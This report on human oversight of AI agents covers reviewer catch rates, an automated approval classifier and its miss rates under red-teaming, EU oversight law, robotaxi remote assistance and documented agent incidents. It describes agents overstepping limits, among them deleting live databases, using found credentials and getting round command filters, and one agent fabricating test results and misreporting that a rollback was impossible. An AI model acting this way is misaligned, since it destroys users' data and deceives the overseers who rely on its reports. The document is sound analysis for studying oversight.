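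When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, software may warn of an allergy, an unsuitable dose or a dangerous combination. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of these alerts. Where experts checked the overrides afterwards, they judged between 29% and 100% of them appropriate. A high override rate therefore does not by itself show rubber-stamping, which means approving cases without examining them well enough to catch the bad ones.

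Two of the studies show that the override rate can be misleading. In one, intensive-care staff overrode 93% of dose alerts, and the experts agreed with 89% of these decisions. In the other, doctors overrode 78% of alerts about patients' kidney function, and the experts agreed with only 29% of these decisions. So staff wrongly dismissed about 10% of all the alerts in the first hospital and 55% in the second, even though the second had the lower override rate.

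### Why an approval rate proves so little

Suppose two reviewers each receive the same 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and each approves 93% of the requests. One reads carefully and refuses all 10 harmful requests, along with 60 harmless ones that look suspicious. The other refuses 70 requests at random.

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 930 | 930 |
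| Harmless requests refused | 60 | 69.3 |
| Harmful requests refused | 10 | 0.7 |
| Harmful requests approved | 0 | 9.3 |

The random reviewer has a 48% chance of approving every harmful request. A manager who saw only the approval rates could not tell the two reviewers apart. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. That figure is consistent with either reviewer, though critics of human review often cite it.

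An approval rate puts an upper limit on a reviewer's accuracy. A reviewer who approved 99.5% of these requests would have refused only five, so at least five harmful ones must have got through. To measure accuracy more fully, we need to know what share of harmful requests the reviewer refuses and what share of harmless ones, and both require test cases whose right answers are already known.

### How well people review AI agents

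In a test published by Anthropic, a research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know which behaviour was being studied. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

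Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused just six of the 116 it missed, although at their overall catch rate of 13.6% they would have refused about 16. The commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. Using both the check and a person would have blocked 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

Anthropic used this result to justify making the automated check the default in its own product. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, and a developer working on a company's live database would presumably read more carefully. Even so, the result is hard to dismiss, because a clearly dangerous command should be the easiest kind to catch.

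Other requests look harmless because the danger lies in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, and the file has an ordinary name. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 such requests, half of which they should have refused. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

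| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

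People can judge much better when they see the information they need, though they take about twice as long. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from organising it could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 more. Volunteers with the best prompt still approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. Half of the requests they saw were harmful, which gave them an advantage over real reviewers. The low-prevalence effect suggests that they would miss more if only one in a hundred were harmful.

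Besides approving work without looking, people can miss defects and still be confident in the result. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's programs contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal, and participants knew the tests covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

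In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmers did some checking beyond the compulsory tests. Their checks produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35 cases, and in five of those they didn't understand the evidence. Common mistakes were rerunning an example that already worked and asking the agent to check its own code. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no difference.

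A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task the agent had obviously failed. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The second group had six people, so this is weak evidence that a run of good work could quickly restore misplaced trust.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people who checked a web-browsing agent. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer despite human supervision. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but did not make their final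 judgements meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

Supervision can work, though. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs in 14 of 16 tasks. They often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But they focused on the path it had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page, where they became easier to manipulate.

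Outside the laboratory, some people turn off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not how it would affect the files, such as a command to run a script whose contents the user couldn't see.

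### What makes review better

Planting test cases is the most direct way to find out whether reviewers are paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest hiding known errors in an agent's output and recording whether the user catches them. Airports similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. If a reviewer catches 45 of 50 planted cases, their true catch rate for similar cases is probably between 78% and 97%, which is far more informative than an approval rate.

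Planted cases should also make harmful requests seem less rare. Adding 50 of them to the 1,000 requests in the earlier example raises the harmful share from 1% to almost 6%. It is less certain that this makes people more alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including having two people search together and forcing them to answer more slowly. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and this also increased false alarms. In breast screening, planted cases did no better than a second reader, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Nobody can plant a kind of danger that nobody has thought of, so a high score on planted cases is weak evidence that people would judge the strangest cases well.

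Another remedy is to ask less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that escalating more actions can make an agent less safe, because every request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. In the harm formula, people stop a share *r* × *j* of the harmful actions. If a system escalates 95% of harmful actions among hundreds of harmless requests, and tired reviewers catch 20% of those they see, 19% are stopped. If it escalates only 80% but with few harmless requests, and reviewers catch 60%, 48% are stopped. The drawback is that the share of harmful actions never escalated rises from 5% to 20%. Models of expert drift also support asking less often.

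People also seem to engage more with some requests than with others. Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to run a single command but 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. Plans may need more changes than commands do. But a developer can also judge a plan more easily than an isolated line of code, because the plan describes what the agent is trying to achieve.

A reviewer can also form an independent judgement before seeing the machine's answer. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and other ways of making people think first. People followed wrong AI advice less often with these designs, but liked them less than designs that let them accept an answer straight away. The result fits the wildlife experiment by Bondi and colleagues, which also supported withholding the AI's guess. Forming an independent judgement takes time, so the method is better suited to reviewing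 a change to a program than to dealing with a car that is blocking an intersection.

Employers can change reviewers' jobs as well as the screens they use. Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating people between tasks, making sure reviewers have the expertise to evaluate what they see, and separating reviewers from anyone who benefits when the output is approved. A programmer on a deadline who has to approve his own coding agent's actions lacks that separation, because he benefits when they go through.

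### What the law asks of human overseers

Many governments require human oversight without asking whether it works. The legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect. He also thinks the policies do harm, because they make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and shift the blame to the front-line workers who are supposed to correct the algorithms. Green would require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works before using an algorithm. This seems reasonable, because catch rates in the studies above vary widely between arrangements.

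Article 14 of the EU's AI Act takes a different approach. It applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to a degree that suits the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
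- stay aware of automation bias, which the Article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

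The list covers the problems of noticing, skill and approval, and the two-person rule is a form of independent judgement. But Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure the actual rate. A company might argue that a trained reviewer, an override button and a warning about automation bias are enough. A regulator could reply that the Article requires effective oversight, and that a reviewer who catches 14% of dangerous commands isn't effective.

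The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on July 27. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the requirements will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to driverless cars, which come under the EU's separate rules for approving vehicles.

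## Do escalation channels shrink as systems improve?

A law can require a company to appoint overseers, but the company and its users decide how often the system calls them and how many people are available to respond. Those decisions change as the system improves. A fleet that asks for help half as often needs fewer remote workers. Companies and users also have reasons to reduce requests, since each one may use paid staff time, leave a car stopped in the road or break a programmer's concentration. Someone who has watched an agent succeed a hundred times has less reason to keep checking it, and software may eventually take over the checking. Even the idealised robot in the off-switch game has less reason to wait for a person as it becomes more certain that its action is good.

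A smaller channel can still be a good sign, because requests may fall when the system becomes more competent and *n*, the number of hard cases in the harm formula, falls. But requests may also fall because *r*, the share of hard cases the system recognises, has fallen, so more of them go wrong unnoticed. If the company then cuts its staff, *j* may fall too, because answers come later.

### How experienced users supervise a coding agent

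The most detailed public data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). At that time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, but users could turn on full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned it on roughly 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn starts when Claude begins to work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Claude paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

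Trust seems to explain part of the change. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes. By early January, one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so better models can't be the whole cause.

Anthropic concludes that people oversee Claude differently as they gain experience. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. The company thinks the important thing is for people to be in a position to intervene, and it advises governments against requiring a person to approve every action.

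This is plausible, and losing some approvals may do little harm, since people approve many dangerous commands anyway. But an action that needs approval waits for a person, whereas someone who has to interrupt it must be watching at the right moment, and deleting a database can take less than a second.

The rise in interruptions is also weak evidence that users are vigilant. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, only about 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

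A turn can also contain more work than it used to. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that each prompt from a novice led to about five actions and each prompt from an expert to about 12. Expertise in a subject differs from experience with the product, but if the same gap held between new and experienced users, interruptions would fall from 1 per 100 actions to 0.75, even though the rate per turn nearly doubled.

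The February study also found that people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex on Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build their own agents. This counts against the idea that people save their attention for difficult work. Both figures are upper limits because Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected a person where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

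Most of the study concerns one product for programmers, who can test what an agent produces before they use it. Some of the shift to auto-approval may just be users finding a setting they had wanted from the start. All the users compared had signed up within the previous five months, so those who had reached 750 sessions were unusually heavy users and perhaps more trusting ones.

Later figures suggest that many people wanted fewer prompts. According to Anthropic, by the summer of 2026 a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts. In June, nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and almost all of them had rules broad enough to allow practically anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

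### Software in place of the approver

Anthropic shifted most approvals in Claude Code from users to software, arguing that users accepted 93% of prompts anyway and stopped paying close attention to them. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the new mode as a preview in March, and the mode started to become the default in August.

In auto mode, low-risk actions such as reading files or editing code inside the project run unchecked. A classifier, itself a language model, judges most other actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. A fast filter stops anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the filter stopped.

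Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real "overeager" actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, and 1,000 simulated attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Simulated leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

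The second pass makes false alarms about 20 times rarer, but it lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. Few companies disclose this tradeoff so openly. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, asking Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a program) doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code.

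When the classifier blocks an action, Claude gets the reason and looks for a safer approach or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approvals only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. If no user is present, it shuts down instead. Dangerous actions that the classifier misses don't count towards either limit, so if it misses all of them, the session will never be escalated to a person.

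Whether this is erosion depends on whom the classifier replaces. Anthropic describes the 17% as a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip the prompts and "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. It still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. But careful reviewers seem to be rare, since paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

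Data from real use agree with the controlled test. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so part of the gap may reflect who uses which mode. Together, though, the two sources are fairly good evidence that average protection improved while people did less of the approving.

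A company can also test software and fix its flaws in ways it can't with a tired programmer. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier for two weeks, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed.

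The drawback is that failures become more alike, because a flaw in the classifier affects every user at once, whereas careless programmers make mistakes at different times. When Anthropic described the design, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is from the same family as the agents it checks, so both may miss the same problems.

Cursor, a rival coding tool, has made a similar change. According to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, commands on an approved list run immediately, others run in a sandbox (an isolated environment) where possible, and a classifier judges the rest. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that the classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats lead to at least one interruption. Before the change, some business customers had roughly 40% of their actions blocked.

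Cursor's 4% is not comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%, which is the share of ordinary actions that the classifier blocks by mistake. Gomes and McPeak also give no miss rate, so their figures show that users are interrupted less but not whether they are safer. Auto-review is now the default for new users. Existing users could turn it on without meaning to, because the approval card has an "Enable Auto-review" box ticked by default, according to a reply on Cursor's forum, in *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, to a user whose settings kept changing.

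### Fewer questions from Waymo's cars

Waymo reduced its cars' requests to remote staff after the staff failed to keep up with them. After the San Francisco blackout in December 2025, Waymo announced that it was refining its early confirmation checks at dark traffic lights "to match our current scale". In January it told the state's utilities regulator that it could now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights also sets off an internal alert. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a Waymo product director as saying that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

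This will probably make the next blackout less harmful. The cars handled most dark signals without trouble in December, and much of the disruption came from the queue. The alert is a clear improvement because it lets staff learn of a danger that nobody can see from a single car. Still, Waymo has relaxed a check at intersections where a wrong decision could send a car into cross traffic. Waymo's account doesn't include how often a worker told a car to wait when it would otherwise have gone, which we would need to know to judge whether the check was worth keeping.

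Little public information exists on how staffing changes as fleets grow. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress. Wang Haojun of the Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai considers the remote assistance ratio one of the keys to operating at scale, Longport reports. Waymo has disclosed its ratio for only one date, in February 2026, when it had about one worker for every 43 cars. At a hearing in March, its representatives declined to give San Francisco's supervisors a ratio, SFCTA reports. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood said he hoped the company would keep its commitments to expand staffing, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

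*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the fleet had grown to about 4,000 cars by October 2026 and that Waymo plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. Suppose that by then each car asks for help a fifth as often as in February 2026. Total requests would rise by only a third, and 93 workers could handle them at the same pace as the original 70. But if a tenth of the fleet asked for help at once, each worker would face about 21 requests, compared with about 4 in February 2026. A company that sets staff numbers by average demand therefore becomes less able to cope with a surge as its cars improve, unless it keeps people in reserve.

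### Lower error rates, larger totals

Growth in use can also outweigh progress in reliability. Suppose a system takes 10 million actions a year and one in 10,000 is a missed case. If developers reduce that rate to one in 50,000 while use grows twentyfold, the number of missed cases rises from 1,000 to 4,000 a year.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per year | 10 million | 200 million |
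| Missed cases per action | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Missed cases per year | 1,000 | 4,000 |

The system is five times as reliable, but total harm quadruples if the average missed case does as much damage as before. To keep missed cases at 1,000 a year, the developers would have to reduce the miss rate to one in 200,000. If one missed case in a thousand is a disaster, disasters rise from one a year to four.

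Total harm from the system can be a misleading measure, because people make mistakes too. If people would otherwise have done the extra 190 million actions and got one in 10,000 wrong, they would have made 19,000 mistakes. The combined number of mistakes by people and the system would then fall from 20,000 a year to 4,000. Waymo's crash record supports this kind of argument for driving. The argument is weaker for coding agents, which also do a lot of work that nobody would have done otherwise. It also doesn't account for the size of the worst mistake, which may grow if one flaw affects 20 times as many copies.

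### What people do with the attention they save

The optimistic view is that fewer requests leave people free to think about the decisions that matter. In its study of expertise, Anthropic had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. They also seem to take planning more seriously, since they reject a far larger share of Claude's plans than of its individual commands.

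This division of labour makes sense for quality. A programmer who catches a bad plan prevents hours of wasted work, and reading every command leaves less energy for reviewing the plan. Fewer harmless requests should also make the remaining ones easier to judge, because a larger share of them deserve attention.

It is less convincing for safety, because many of the dangerous actions in Anthropic's incident log arose while Claude was carrying out a task. One user asked Claude to clean up old branches (separate versions of a program's code), which was a harmless plan, but Claude deleted branches on the shared server. In another session, Claude ran into a login error and began searching for other credentials it could use. A person who approved the plan and then stopped watching would have missed both actions. Protection against this kind of harm now depends mainly on the classifier and on restrictions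 on what the agent can reach.

Fewer requests also mean less practice for the people who answer them. If a remote worker used to see a certain kind of accident scene once a week and now sees it once a year, they will need training exercises to stay competent, as Bainbridge argued in the 1980s about operators.

### California's counterweight

A regulator can require a company to keep an escalation channel open even when the company has little commercial reason to. Rules the California DMV adopted in April 2026 set licensing and training requirements for remote staff and require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also declare a zone off limits, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave.

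The two-minute rule reverses the usual direction of escalation because officials alert the company to a danger, so no car has to recognise that it is driving towards a fire. The 30-second rule is useful because it still applies when demand is highest, so a company that staffed for average demand would break it.

However, the DMV's summary of the rules mentions no minimum number of remote workers per car and no deadline for answering a request from a car. A company could answer every call from the fire department promptly and still leave hundreds of cars waiting. The DMV can now restrict the size of a company's fleet, as well as where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive, so it could make growth conditional on adequate staffing. Inside Global Tech adds that companies must now submit a "safety case", a documented argument for the system's safety, before they get a permit, which gives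 the DMV a chance to ask about surges in requests in advance. The rules may not last in their present form, since the California Teamsters have promised legal action and some state and federal politicians want to overturn them.

### Telling erosion from improvement

The number of requests alone can't show whether a channel has shrunk for good reasons. For example, a hypothetical system makes 900 requests one year and 180 the next, with no false alarms in either year.

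| | Hard cases | Recognised | Requests | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 100 |
| This year, if only competence improved | 200 | 90% | 180 | 20 |
| This year, if only recognition got worse | 1,000 | 18% | 180 | 820 |
| This year, if both changed | 400 | 45% | 180 | 220 |

In the last row, the system has improved enough to have 60% fewer hard cases, but it misses more than twice as many hard cases as before. Similarly, some language models learned more facts but abstained less often when they didn't know the answer.

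To tell these possibilities apart, a company has to look for mistakes among the cases the system handled alone. Checking a random sample works while missed cases are common. But if one action in 50,000 is a missed case, a sample of 10,000 actions has an 82% chance of containing none, so the company would also have to examine near misses, complaints and accidents. It can also replay old cases that needed human help to check whether the new version solves them or just no longer escalates them.

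Other figures would show whether human review is still working. One is how often a reviewer's answer changes what the system would have done, because a check that never changes anything is a good candidate for removal. Another is how long cases wait for an answer, both on average and in the busiest hour of the year. A third is the share of planted cases that reviewers catch, measured every few months, which would show whether they are losing skill or attention.

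Very little of this data is public. Driverless-vehicle companies refused to tell Senator Markey's office even how often their cars request help, and California's monthly reports won't include that figure. Anthropic has published more than most, including a miss rate for its classifier. It could test each version of the classifier on the same 52 overeager actions and a growing set of new ones, and publish the results alongside the number of times Claude Code escalates to a person.

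## How much damage can be done before a person can act?

When a dangerous action goes ahead without anyone reviewing it, somebody has to notice the damage and stop it. The loss by then is roughly

*L* = min(*vt*, *M*)

- *L* is the loss before anyone intervenes.
- *v* is the rate at which harm builds up.
- *t* is the response time, which includes noticing the problem, finding the cause and stopping it.
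- *M* is the most the system can destroy or spend, given what it can reach.

The formula treats *v* as constant, which is a simplification. The final loss can also be smaller than *L* because people can sometimes undo the damage.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of about 550 failures of coding agents, describes a slow failure in which an assistant deleted 3,421 lines of working code over an eight-hour session. At that average rate, a programmer who checked the work every hour could have stopped the assistant after it had deleted about 430 lines.

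The trading firm Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012, or about $10 million a minute. If its staff had stopped the software after five minutes, the firm would still have lost about $50 million at that rate. To keep the loss below $1 million, they would have had to stop it within about six seconds.

Some systems reach *M* before anyone can respond. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds. Cutting a reviewer's response time from ten minutes to one would have made no difference.

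### Knight Capital

The Securities and Exchange Commission's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes the failure in detail. Knight's software split customers' orders for shares into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The firm wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began on August 1, 2012. This code reused a flag, a setting in each order, that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers.

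Power Peg needed a running count of the shares traded to stop when an order was complete. In 2005 engineers moved that count to another part of the software and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012 a technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody else checked the work.

When the market opened, the eighth server ran Power Peg and kept sending orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back.

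From about 8:01 a.m. until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. But their monitoring tool didn't display the account's limit or raise an alarm, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy.

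People then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, so orders arriving there set off Power Peg too. The case had reached people, but *j* in the harm formula was low because they had to diagnose an unfamiliar fault while losses mounted.

The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any control that would stop orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at the limit would have acted almost immediately. Knight already had such a stop for some strategies in another trading group. Federal rules required brokers to have controls that blocked orders above preset capital limits. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under those rules.

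### Agents that deleted live data

Public reports of AI agents damaging live systems have become common, but they don't show how often it happens. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogue 487 records of agent-related events in *The Agent Incident Registry*, including 92 failures that no attacker triggered, 87 of which led to real harm. The researchers warn against reading these numbers as failure rates, because nobody has counted all the times agents ran without trouble.

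Four cases are unusually well documented:

| Case | Did the agent ask first? | Had anyone told it not to act? | Time taken | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | No | Yes, repeatedly | Not published | Yes |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Unclear | No such instruction reported | Reported 13-hour interruption | Service resumed |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | It announced its plan | No | Not recorded | Yes, after 24 hours |
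| PocketOS, April 2026 | No | It had general safety rules | 9 seconds | Yes |

Replit sells an agent that builds software from plain-language instructions. According to the AI Incident Database's *Replit* page, the agent reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody should make changes. It also fabricated test results. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told the user, Jason Lemkin, that he couldn't roll the database back to an earlier state. In a post quoted by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could recover. Replit's chief executive called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced an automatic separation between test and live databases.

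Reuters relays a Financial Times report that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls rather than AI, and described a brief interruption to one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions. It told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*). Amazon has a point, since a person with the same access could have made the same mistake, but narrower access would have prevented it in either case.

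In the DataTalks.Club case, a person was present but didn't stop the agent. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), Alexey Grigorev describes using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems according to a file listing what exists. After Grigorev moved to a new laptop without that file, Terraform began building duplicates. He asked Claude to remove them and gave it an archive from the old machine. Claude unpacked the archive, replacing the current file with one that included the live course platform. Claude then said it would use Terraform's "destroy" command because this would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought that sounded logical. The command deleted the platform, two and a half years of students' work, and the backups he could see.

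PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Crane, writes that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's database and attached backups with a single request to Railway, its cloud provider. The agent had found an access token, a kind of password for software, on the user's machine. According to a passage quoted by The Daily WTF, PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and hadn't known it could delete data. Computing reports a 30-hour outage. Railway later recovered the data.

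Other stories are less reliable. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* relies on a Reddit post that its author has since removed. In October 2026 a Swedish newspaper reported that an AI agent had deleted a finished television series. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved. The raw footage survived, but the series had to be edited again and its launch was delayed until 2027.

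### How many actions can nobody undo?

Anthropic estimated in February 2026 that 0.8% of agent actions on its API were irreversible. Even that small share could account for most of the harm. Suppose mistakes are equally common among reversible and irreversible actions, and a mistake costs $10 if someone can undo it and $10,000 if nobody can. Irreversible actions would then account for about 89% of the expected loss. If irreversible losses are also heavy-tailed, a few of them could make up most of that 89%.

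When agents cause trouble, the loss is often permanent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* finds that users could not recover everything in 40% of the cases where the outcome was known. They recovered easily in 31% and with substantial effort in 29%. People probably report permanent losses more often than ones they fix quickly, so the true share of permanent losses may be lower. The agent's own reaction doesn't help much, because in 68% of the cases where it was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

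Whether an action is reversible often depends on the system around it. When a Railway customer deleted data through the company's website, they had 48 hours to undo it. The same deletion through the programming interface, which the PocketOS agent used, took effect immediately. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about another deletion that April, a Railway employee told a customer that the interface deleted data permanently, with no grace period. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway added the 48-hour delay to the interface after the PocketOS case. Users now have two days to notice an agent's mistake, even though the agents are no more careful than before.

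Delays and backups can't reverse everything. Nobody can make an attacker forget a leaked password, and Knight couldn't simply take back its trades.

### Limits that don't wait for a judgement

**Restricted permissions** reduce *M*. Railway offers tokens that cover only one project, but Abdelwahab admits that its token creation process made it easier to get one with access to everything. Restrictions inside the agent's own software are less dependable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* finds 77 reports in which an agent could get round a rule on its file tools by running a system command instead. In 52 of them, a filter checked the text of a command but missed its effect. For example, a filter that blocks the usual delete command may let through a short program that deletes the same file.

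**Isolated environments** also reduce *M* but are less convenient. Sandboxes contributed to 41 of the reports, either because they blocked legitimate work such as running tests or left valuable files exposed inside. Repeated offers to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox led some users to switch it off. However, keeping test and live systems apart can be cheap. Claude had advised Grigorev to set up his new website separately from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

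**Spending and rate caps:** Spending caps limit the total loss, and rate caps limit *v*. They would suit the 48 incidents in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* in which agents caused direct financial losses. Knight's unconnected $2 million limit shows that a cap has to block the next action automatically. But a low cap will also stop legitimate work on an unusually busy day.

**Backups** leave *L* unchanged but let people reverse more of it, as long as the agent can't delete them too. At DataTalks.Club, the cloud provider found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account. Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster. Both owners were lucky that their providers held copies the owners didn't know about. Grigorev now restores a copy of the database every night and checks that it works. His upgrade to faster support added about 10% to his cloud bill.

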